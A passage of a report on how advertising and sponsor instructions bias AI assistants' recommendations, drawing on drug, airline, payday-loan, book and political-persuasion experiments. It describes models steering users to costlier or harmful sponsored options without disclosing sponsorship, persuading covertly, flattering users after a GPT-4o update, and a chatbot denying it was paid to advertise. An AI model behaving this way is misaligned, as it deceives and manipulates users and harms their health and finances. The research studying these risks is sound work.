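A user could ask an assistant whether an advertisement influenced its answer, but the reply would also be generated text and might not reflect what changed the recommendation. The operator's staff can be wrong in the same way as the trainees. A company that tells users advertisers cannot influence its assistant may be sincere, as most of the trainees presumably were, and may not check because it is confident this is true.

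### How routine testing can favour a sponsor

Routine product testing could favour advertisers without anyone intending it, as in the earlier example of home blood pressure monitors. An invented assistant that answers questions about poor sleep shows how quickly the effect could build up. Some answers start with habits, such as getting up at the same time each day, and others start with supplements. Doctors generally recommend changing habits first, but users like both kinds of answer equally. Supplement makers advertise below the answers and pay $3 a click. Answers that start with habits get one click per 100, and those that start with supplements get two.

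At the start of the year, 20 out of 100 answers start with supplements. Each month the developers test two new versions, which differ slightly for reasons unrelated to advertising.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that start with supplements, per 100 | 19 | 21 |
| Satisfied users, per 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Clicks on advertisements, per 10,000 answers | 119 | 121 |
| Revenue per million answers | $35,700 | $36,300 |

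The company releases version B because its rule is to release whichever version earns more, provided users are no less satisfied. The difference in clicks is tiny, but a test with about 2.4 million answers from each version would identify the more profitable one about 98 times in 100. A popular assistant could easily give that many answers.

If the company makes a similar choice every month, about 31 answers in 100 will start with supplements after a year. If the company had ignored revenue and settled ties by tossing a coin, the share would have been as likely to fall as to rise. Nobody decided to promote supplements. User ratings did not prevent the change because people who try a supplement cannot tell whether a regular bedtime would have helped more.

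The drift happens only if revenue is part of the decision. OpenAI has promised to put user trust ahead of revenue. If it applies that promise to ordinary product tests, it cannot use the rule that the company in this example uses.

A similar process has already changed ChatGPT in a way its developers did not want, though without advertising. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. A signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main training signal, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because user tests were favourable. The episode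 shows that user feedback and testing can produce behaviour that developers did not intend, but not that revenue has done so.

### When the adviser does not know about the money

Withholding information about who pays would protect a language model less than it would protect a doctor. A doctor who knew nothing about a payment could not feel indebted for it or read the evidence with it in mind, so ignorance would protect her from two of the five causes. A model can still be swayed when its context contains no advertisements and its instructions do not mention partners. In the sleep example, the model had no information about the supplement makers, but the company still selected the version that earned more from their advertisements. The model might also retrieve a sponsor's web pages without any information that the sponsor pays the operator.

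A hospital might receive money from a maker of artificial knees while its surgeons receive nothing. The hospital can put that maker's knee at the top of a surgeon's ordering screen, stock fewer alternatives and invite the maker to run staff training. The surgeon may start using the knee more without feeling that she owes anyone a favour. Larkin and colleagues found that promoted drugs lost market share after hospitals restricted sales visits, which suggests that an employer's rules can affect what doctors choose.

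A sponsored assistant is more like the surgeon than like a doctor who eats a drug representative's sandwiches, because an organisation takes the money and controls the conditions under which the surgeon or assistant works. But the surgeon may notice that her ordering screen has changed, and she can ask why, use a different knee implant or tell her patient. A model can decline some instructions, but its developer decides in training which ones, and the developer may be the company taking the money.

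### Where the comparison with doctors fails

Commercial influence on an assistant could do more damage than the same influence on a doctor:

- One instruction can change millions of conversations on the same day. Sales representatives have to win over doctors one by one, and their competitors visit the same offices. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that it had "so many people depending on a single system for guidance", as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports.
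- The influence need not fade. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that the rise in prescribing after a first payment lasted about nine months, but an instruction keeps working until someone deletes it. Qiu and Mei add that a brand preference stored in an assistant's memory of a user can affect all their later conversations.
- Doctors vary, and some refuse to see representatives at all. Every copy of a model has the same training, so a patient who asks the same assistant again is not getting a second opinion.

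In other respects an assistant is easier to protect:

- Testers can question it thousands of times.
- The company can correct every copy at once. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, and Constellation Research reports that the process took 24 hours. No hospital could change its doctors' habits that quickly.
- The operator can keep an advertisement out of the model's context altogether, whereas a doctor cannot unsee the logo on a clipboard.

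These advantages help only if the company uses them. OpenAI could have tested the GPT-4o update for flattery as many times as it liked, but it had no test for this, and it withdrew the update only after users complained.

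## Experiments that put advertisements and sponsors before AI models

Researchers can test whether sponsorship changes a model's answers by asking it the same question with and without the commercial element and comparing the results. This counterfactual test avoids the selection problem in the research on lunches, because the researchers choose which questions come with an advertisement. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the advertisement caused the difference.

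### A drug advertisement before the patient's case

Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the test of 12 models that Shryock reported, and published it as *Ad-verse Effects* in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November. According to Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, the models were February 2026 versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, and in the main experiment the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. Sometimes it received only the case, and sometimes a real advertisement for one of the drugs, clearly labelled as paid, came immediately before the case. The advertisement described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it.

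The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6 per cent of answers with the advertisement and 35 per cent without it, a difference of 12.7 percentage points before rounding, or about one answer in eight. Random choice among four drugs would have selected each one 25 per cent of the time, so the models already favoured these drugs without the advertisement.

In only four of the 396 combinations of a model and a case (12 models and 33 cases), the advertised drug went from appearing in none of the answers to appearing in all of them. Two of the four involved dapagliflozin, with different models answering the same heart failure case.

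Omar and colleagues analysed 258,559 answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the average effect. Asking about the same patient hundreds of times makes the result for that patient precise, but the 33 cases cover only a small part of what people ask doctors, so the average may not hold for medicine in general.

The effect also varied widely between developers. Jeannot reports that the advertisement moved the three Gemini models by more than 20 points each and OpenAI's models by between 3 and 18. Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. A model can therefore have a drug advertisement in its context without favouring the drug, at least on average. The experiment did not establish why, and an average near zero could combine cases where the advertisement made the model favour the drug more with cases where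 it made the model favour it less.

Readers would have had little warning of the advertising. Omar and colleagues had the models explain some of their choices in free text, and only 29.9 per cent of these answers mentioned the advertisement. The rate ranged from 5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 56 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence in their choices did not change.

The free-text answers also repeated the advertiser's claims. Answers that chose the advertised drug contained 52.7 per cent of the claims in the advertisement, and the other answers contained 19.4 per cent. The models may have taken their reasons from the advertisement, but an accurate advertisement lists a drug's real advantages, and anyone recommending the drug would mention some of them. If most of the other answers recommended different drugs, part of the gap would exist even if the advertisement had no influence.

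The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for supplements unsupported by evidence or for clearly inferior drugs. They mostly shifted the choice between acceptable treatments, and the answers stayed within clinical guidelines, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026) also reported. Omar and colleagues did not examine costs, so the advertisements could still lead patients to equally good drugs at several times the price. They also did not examine whether patients or doctors would act on the changed advice.

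### How the test differs from products on sale

In this experiment, the advertisement was in the model's context, but OpenAI and OpenEvidence both say they keep advertising separate from answers. If that is accurate, there is no reason to expect a 12.7-point shift in an ordinary ChatGPT answer with an advertisement below it.

The result is better evidence of what could happen if advertisements were not kept separate from the model. It applies most directly when a ChatGPT user asks about an advertisement, or when an operator puts advertising into the model's context. A promotional web page retrieved by the assistant might have even more influence than the advertisements in the experiment, because it would not necessarily be labeled as advertising.

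The size of the effect is uncertain even for those situations. Each test conversation contained one advertisement and one question. In a longer conversation, the advertisement might matter less as text accumulated, or the model might keep repeating its claims. The models also had to pick one drug from a list, whereas a patient who asks an open question will often get several suggestions. The advertisement might then affect which drug comes first, or how favourably the model describes the advertised drug. Omar and colleagues did not test specialised clinical assistants such as OpenEvidence.

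### Telling models to favour an airline

An operator can also promote a sponsor through the system prompt. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models from the Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The system prompt made the model a flight-booking assistant and encouraged it, but did not require it, to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The user asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so a model's existing preference for an airline could not explain the results.

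Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The main results include no version without sponsorship, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than in the drug experiment. But the flights ran on comparable schedules, and an assistant with no reason to favour one would presumably rarely recommend paying twice as much.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average, and left out the price 21 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors would not have flagged any of these answers.

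A third experiment concerned payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's system prompt included an instruction to promote certain lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models shown in the results recommended the loans at least 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did.

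| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship of an alternative flight | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The middle column averages the rates that Wu and colleagues give for richer and poorer users and for different levels of reasoning. Grok pushed the expensive flight hardest but was the most open about who was paying, while Claude pushed it least and was the least open, so a single score for resistance to sponsors would hide how the models differ.

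Claude's disclosure also differed between the two studies. Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed an airline's sponsorship, but Opus 4.6 mentioned the drug advertisement more often than any other model Omar and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that the advertisement was labeled, while the airline deal appeared only in the operator's instructions, which models may treat as private.

Models recommended the expensive flight 64.1 per cent of the time to users who seemed well-off and 48.6 per cent of the time to those who seemed poorer. If the same happened with medicines, an assistant might suggest the brand-name drug more often to a patient who mentioned a good job. Some of the figures for individual models are doubtful, though. Wu and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27 per cent in one place and 0 in another, and only the 0 fits the model's overall average.

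Wu and colleagues tested whether telling models to put customers first would stop them favouring the sponsored flight. Many models did recommend it less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90 per cent of the time even when the instruction was to act only in the customer's interest. The sponsorship instruction was still in the system prompt, and perhaps any further discussion of whose interests to serve drew attention to it.

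### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Like Wu and colleagues, they used another language model as a judge to classify many of the answers. Working from the published description alone, they first got some badly wrong results, which they traced to three hidden failures:

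1. They allowed the judge only 64 tokens (words or word fragments) for its verdict. One judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software filed every answer as unclear. Models seemed to recommend the sponsored flight 4.7 per cent of the time, when the figure should have been around 65.
2. Several models returned their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The software recorded an empty answer and never sent it to the judge, which made models seem less likely to bring up sponsored flights.
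3. The judge read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. Non-disclosure seemed to occur in 3 per cent of cases, when the original paper had led them to expect about 96.

The first failure would have led readers to conclude that models mostly ignore sponsors, and the third that models nearly always disclose them. Readers could not have spotted either failure in a table of results, and anyone who turns experiments like these into routine audits could repeat them.

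After fixing the failures, Maier and colleagues found that the ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. These figures depend on the judge, since two other judges put the average for the same answers at 65 and 71 per cent. A second test therefore supports the broad finding that sponsorship instructions work on many models, but the precise percentages are less reliable.

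A sponsor needs to get into a model's instructions to influence it, but the size of the commission it pays the operator makes little difference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent of the ticket price changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

The payday loan result looked even worse the second time, with the ten downloadable models promoting the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted promotion by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer warning the user against payday loans would also have counted. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2 per cent. Thirty answers are too few to support that estimate, because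 even if all 30 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. The promotion rate would still be very high after correcting for an error of that size.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what users could do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the user's question about flights and left the operator's instructions in place.

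| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten downloadable models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser, not as the booking site | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

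The user's request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations more than any other measure tested, including those on the operator's side. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to act only for the customer reduced its sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 per cent, while the request for a table reduced them to zero. All three judges agreed that the table request nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, so this result is more reliable than the starting rates.

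The table may not explain most of the effect, however. The same request included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which identifies the right choice when one flight costs half as much as the other. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well on the downloadable models. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the price instruction, so the experiment does not show how much the table itself contributes.

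The method would be harder for a patient to use. Both flights and their prices were already in the conversation, so the model could not easily leave one out. A patient who asks for a table of blood pressure drugs depends on the model to choose the drugs. She also may not know which ones are acceptable for her, and that is often why she is asking. A table could still help by making the assistant mention alternatives and their prices.

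### What flights and loans can tell us about medicines

The airline experiments show that an operator can use a mild instruction to get many models to recommend a worse deal, often without the user learning of the sponsorship. The method is not specific to travel, and an operator could replace the airlines with drug makers by editing a few words.

It is much less certain how often models would comply if the product were a drug. Between two similar flights, price is nearly all that matters, and the model is given both prices. Drugs can also differ in side effects, interactions with a patient's other medicines, and the quality of the evidence for them. A model could therefore more easily find a respectable reason to recommend a sponsor's drug than a flight at double the price, which might make it more willing to comply. But developers also train models to be careful with medical questions,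 which might have the opposite effect.

How developers' models rank in one experiment does not reliably predict how they rank in another. Gemini 3 Pro was among the more restrained models in the experiment with airline sponsors, but the Gemini models were the most affected by drug advertisements. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the experiments differ in subject and method, and the model versions may differ too. A hospital that chose an assistant because its model had done well with airline sponsors could still get one that is swayed by drug advertising.

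The results on harmful products seem to conflict. Operators' instructions led most models to suggest payday loans to people in financial trouble, but advertisements did not clearly lead models to recommend inferior drugs. Models may have learned more about bad drugs than about bad loans, or operators' instructions may overcome caution that advertisements cannot. None of these three studies tested an instruction to favour an inferior drug, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

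Until someone runs that experiment, the reassuring result should be treated as evidence only about labelled advertisements. The closest medical parallel to the payday loan is probably an opioid for a patient with long-term back pain, because both offer quick relief and can do serious harm later. But a doctor must prescribe the opioid, which gives the patient a safeguard that a borrower applying directly for a loan lacks.

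### Favourite brands without a sponsor

Models also favour some drug products when no sponsor is paying. Sato and colleagues (2026), from Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, measured this in *Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations*, published in *Nature Health* on 26 October. They tested two models that anyone can download, Llama 4 and MedGemma, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash. They collected about 880,000 answers, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work.

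Sato and colleagues created more than 177,000 fictional patients with different personal and economic circumstances. Wanjek (2026) explains in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that each scenario named both the disease and the active ingredient. The model therefore only had to choose among products containing that ingredient, such as Lipitor and its generic versions for atorvastatin. The study covered 123 disease-ingredient combinations, with an average of 5.5 products approved in the United States for each ingredient.

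On average, a single product received 97.5 per cent of the models' first choices, compared with about 18 per cent if the choices had been spread evenly. The favoured products tended to be original brands rather than generics, and to rank high in Google searches or have their own Wikipedia pages. The models often passed over recently approved products and the ones doctors prescribe most, and sometimes named products no longer on sale (Pace, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*).

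This is a cleaner test of cost than the advertising experiment. Products with the same active ingredient should usually give the patient the same benefit, so any extra that she or her insurer pays for the brand is mostly wasted.

The cause is less clear. Wanjek's title suggests marketing, and decades of promotion probably helped make the brands prominent in the text that models learn from. But the study found a correlation with online visibility, and an original brand is also visible because it was on sale first, often for many years before any competitor. Generics also tend to go by the name of the ingredient, so a model that has to name a product may produce the brand because its name is the most distinctive. If marketing is the cause, it steers the model's answers without any current sponsor paying the operator.

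In a simulation, Sato and colleagues replaced the products real patients received with the ones the models recommended, which raised the yearly cost to pharmacies by $55.6 million. Wanjek describes this as roughly eleven times the original total, which could refer to either the increase or the new total. Either way, the bill would grow from between $5 million and $6 million to about $61 million.

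Actual costs would rise by much less, because pharmacists can often substitute a generic, whereas in the simulation everyone gets the product the model names. The eleven-fold figure also applies only to the simulated prescriptions, not to drug spending as a whole.

Asking the models to prioritize cheaper or generic products helped somewhat, but their recommendations were still concentrated on a small set of products. Asking for the cheapest flight had nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. One likely reason is that the flight prices were in the conversation, while the models had to recall drug prices from training. An assistant with access to a current price list might respond much better to the same request.

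### Paid and unpaid effects compared

The 97.5 per cent in the Osaka study is not directly comparable with the 12.7 points that an advertisement added, because the first is a share of the answers and the second is a change in that share. Measuring the unpaid preference against an even split makes the figures more comparable. The favourite product in the Osaka study was about 79 points above its even share, while the advertised drugs in Omar and colleagues' experiment were 10 points above theirs before any advertising. Some of that 10-point preference may be medically justified, since the drugs were different treatments, but there is much less medical justification for a preference between products with the same ingredient.

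In the drug advertising experiment, the models' existing preference and the effect of the advertisement were about the same size. When models choose between a familiar brand and its generics, their existing preference for the brand can be so strong that its owner would gain almost nothing from advertising. A share of 97.5 per cent could rise by 2.5 percentage points at most. A sponsor has more to gain from advertising a drug that models recommend only sometimes, or a new product that they seldom mention.

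Sponsorship could save patients money if the maker of a cheap generic paid to appear in place of the brand-name drug. But generic manufacturers have little reason to do this, because when several companies sell interchangeable products, one company's advertising partly promotes its competitors.

A counterfactual test would not detect the unpaid preference, because an assistant with this preference names Lipitor with or without an advertisement. Removing all advertising from assistants would leave the preference in place. To find it, researchers need an outside standard, such as the drug prices Sato and colleagues used.

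### Models that have since been replaced

Developers have already released successors to many of the models in these experiments. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus in a paper published in April 2026. By the autumn, the other studies had reported results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered stronger models than any tested here. Older models can remain in use after their successors appear, especially inside other companies' products, so the results are still relevant.

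GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of Maier and colleagues' trials, compared with the 71 per cent they derived from Wu and colleagues' results. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI had probably updated the model between the two studies without changing its name, although differences in method may also have contributed.

More capable models do not always resist sponsors better. Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated users much better than smaller ones did in the Claude and Gemini families, and modestly better in the GPT family. But in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, the larger models favoured the sponsor more.

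## Whether people notice and follow steered advice

The fourth premise is that people act on changed answers without correcting for them. A drug maker's payment can change the treatment of the patient with high blood pressure only if she accepts the assistant's slanted suggestion and remembers to ask her doctor for the drug, and the doctor prescribes it.

### What doctors do when patients ask for a drug

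Drug advertising prompted patients to ask their doctors for brands by name long before chatbots existed, so the best evidence on these requests is old. Kravitz and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in three US cities. The doctors had agreed to take part, but they suspected an actor only 13 per cent of the time.

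Each doctor saw one actor who described major depression and one who described adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by events, for which an antidepressant is much harder to justify. Kravitz and colleagues decided at random whether the actor asked for Paxil by name, asked for medicine in general or made no request.

| What the actor asked for | Prescribed an antidepressant, major depression | Prescribed an antidepressant, adjustment disorder |
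|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil | 53% | 55% |

Each percentage is based on only about 50 visits, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Among the actors portraying adjustment disorder, who had the least need of a prescription, those who asked for Paxil were more than five times as likely to get one as those who made no request. Two-thirds of those prescriptions were for Paxil, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, so about 37 per cent of the actors who asked for it got it. None of those who made no request were given Paxil.

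Requests also did some good. Among actors portraying major depression, doctors offered minimally acceptable care (a drug, a referral or an early follow-up) to 56 per cent of those who asked for nothing, 90 per cent of those who asked for Paxil and 98 per cent of those who asked for medicine in general. Like Shapiro's research on television commercials, this suggests that prompting patients can help people get treatment they would otherwise miss.

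Doctors may give in to patients without changing their medical opinion. In an experiment described in CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing*, doctors read about a patient with an infection. They were more willing to prescribe antibiotics when the patient expected them, yet they put the chance of a bacterial infection at around 40 per cent either way. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) found that patients' requests for the opioid oxycodone and the painkiller Celebrex also changed what doctors prescribed, despite both drugs' drawbacks.

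McKinlay and colleagues found no type of doctor or practice that was more likely to agree, but a survey of primary care doctors, *Physician response to patient request for unnecessary care*, found that those who had dealings with drug or device representatives were more likely to report giving in to such requests. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that the doctors most exposed to drug marketing are also the weakest check on what a sponsored assistant tells their patients.

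The actors always asked because Kravitz and colleagues had told them to, but real patients often don't ask. In *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, people at risk of heart disease who briefly saw drug advertisements reported being more likely to search for information, but no more likely to talk to a doctor. *Does DTC advertising affect physician prescribing habits?*, a review for clinicians, reports that prescribing for depression, allergies and high cholesterol rose after advertising, but prescribing for high blood pressure did not. Drug makers spent more than $8 billion on advertising to the US public in 2023, according to *Health Care Ramifications of Pervasive Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (Kravitz, 2026), so presumably enough viewers do ask to make the advertising profitable.

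There is little recent evidence on requests. Willis, Tham and colleagues surveyed 98 people for *Medical Students and Clinicians’ Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*, a letter published in 2026. Respondents reported frequent requests for weight-loss drugs promoted online, but 85 of them were medical students.

### From a chatbot to the consulting room

The hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues followed real patients from chat to prescription. After someone booked an appointment online, typically about a day ahead, a computer randomly assigned them to receive a link to the chatbot or not. The same doctors saw patients with and without the link, so differences between doctors cannot explain the results.

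Offering the chatbot cut prescriptions by 4.6 percentage points and raised testing by 2.7, but patients used it before only 17.1 per cent of the visits for which they had a link (998 of 5,828). Using the chatbot must therefore have a much larger effect than being offered it.

For every 1,000 visits with a link, about 171 patients used the chatbot and 46 fewer visits ended in a prescription. If the link made no difference to patients who ignored it, the whole reduction came from the 171 users, so using the chatbot lowered their prescription rate by 27 percentage points (46 divided by 171). By the same reasoning, it raised their testing rate by 16 percentage points.

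The smaller figures are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to introduce such a chatbot, because they include people who ignore it. The larger figures cover only patients who chose to use it. These patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, so others might not respond as strongly.

Most users had not asked about drugs or tests. Two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Users mentioned ordinary medication in 11.4 per cent of exchanges, but the chatbot brought it up in 58.9 per cent of its replies. For testing, the figures were 8.5 and 58.2 per cent. An assistant can therefore suggest a treatment to someone who only asked why she had a headache.

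Only 13 per cent of patients answered a survey after the visit. Of those, 84 per cent called the chatbot very helpful and fewer than 1 per cent called it unhelpful. Chen and colleagues did not ask whether it had seemed slanted.

Many doctors had a chance to correct the slant, since 80.6 per cent of the users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor about the chatbot. The effects were largely absent among doctors who believed patients should strictly follow instructions, which suggests that a firm doctor can counteract them. But access to a chatbot may also make patients less willing to defer to their doctor. Among patients offered the chatbot, 84.5 per cent said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90 per cent of the others, although the hospital's records showed no difference in whether they bought their drugs or completed their tests.

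No sponsor paid for this slant, which Chen and colleagues attribute to developers' caution. They found the same pattern when they put the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests without reservation in at least 92 per cent of mentions, but they did so for medication in only 10 to 56 per cent. The experiment is strong evidence that slanted advice affects care in the clinic, but it does not show that sponsors cause such a slant or that advice favouring a sponsor's brand would have as much effect. Doctors may have gone along with the chatbot's caution partly because it was reasonable, given how heavily Chinese hospitals prescribe antibiotics, and they might resist a request for an expensive brand.

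### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. Because the marking was random, the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

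Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The chatbot either just listed the sponsored books first or had instructions to persuade people to choose them. In one version, the participants also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

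| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

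The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and most noticed none. Only 22.3 per cent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias. Those who did notice bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

People who used the chatbot with neutral descriptions chose sponsored books about as often as people who used the search page, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the rate. This matters for health advice because an operator that only decides which product appears first has much less influence than one that lets the sponsor affect what the model writes.

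The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but this difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Labels may help somewhat, but they clearly did not bring choices back to where they would have been without persuasion. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less secure.

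Concealment reduced how often people chose sponsored books by about 20 points, but they still chose them twice as often as they would have by chance. A sponsor worried about its reputation might accept that reduction in exchange for concealment.

The chatbots' methods would be easy to use in medicine. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but success was most closely associated with adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. On average, the openly persuasive chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They rarely invented facts. An assistant comparing the two blood pressure drugs could likewise dwell on the rival's side effects and describe the sponsor's drug more fully.

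Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by offering them $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers conclude that the persuasion produced real conviction. The result could equally mean that most participants didn't much care, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. When the researchers then revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping a book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion versions and by 1 point for the search page.

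It is hard to know whether steering people toward particular drugs would be easier or harder than steering them toward particular books. People presumably take more care over a prescription than over a free novel. But they know their own taste in books, while they often have no basis for preferring one blood pressure drug to another and won't find out later which would have suited them better.

### Advertisements written into the answer

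*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, tested a chatbot that worked products into ordinary advice. For example, it would mention the app MyFitnessPal to someone who asked for a diet and exercise routine. Tang and colleagues recruited 179 people for what they described as a study of chatbot personality. The participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, using GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Some got no advertising, some got unlabeled product mentions in the answers, and some got the same mentions with a small "Sponsored" link.

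Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people who received advertising noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant who noticed course providers thought the chatbot had named them "simply because they are popular". Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. People using GPT-4o rated the version with unlabelled advertising as more credible and more helpful than the version without advertising, so an operator relying on user ratings would not have noticed a problem.

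About half of the 58 people in the labelled groups noticed the label, and only a few clicked on it. More people questioned the chatbot. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. This suggests that asking an assistant whether a sponsor influenced its answer may not protect patients.

Twenty-one participants said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, mostly on diet, exercise and health. One planned to try its meal plan and another its baking tips. Some of the 21 saw no advertising, so the number indicates how readily people take a chatbot's advice but doesn't measure how much advertising changes what they do. The advertising was also unusually heavy, because the chatbot added a product to every answer where one was remotely relevant. Each version had only about 30 users, so a larger study would be needed to confirm the differences in ratings. The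 failure to recognize advertising is better supported, because Salvi and colleagues found much the same thing with ten times as many people.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence that people may resist a slanted assistant comes from politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. The chatbot had no slant for the first four weeks. For the next eight, they instructed it to argue quietly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

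Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. In another group, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot openly argue the case in a single conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

One reason for the weak effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Health differs because a patient who asks which drug to request has raised the subject herself. Health was also the main topic of about a tenth of the ChatGPT conversations in the Rutgers panel.

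The rarity of the persuasive mentions doesn't fully explain their small effect. After adjusting for the people the chatbot never reached, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive mentions as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short. A typical conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Mentioning a supplement in passing during a chat about work stress may likewise have little effect.

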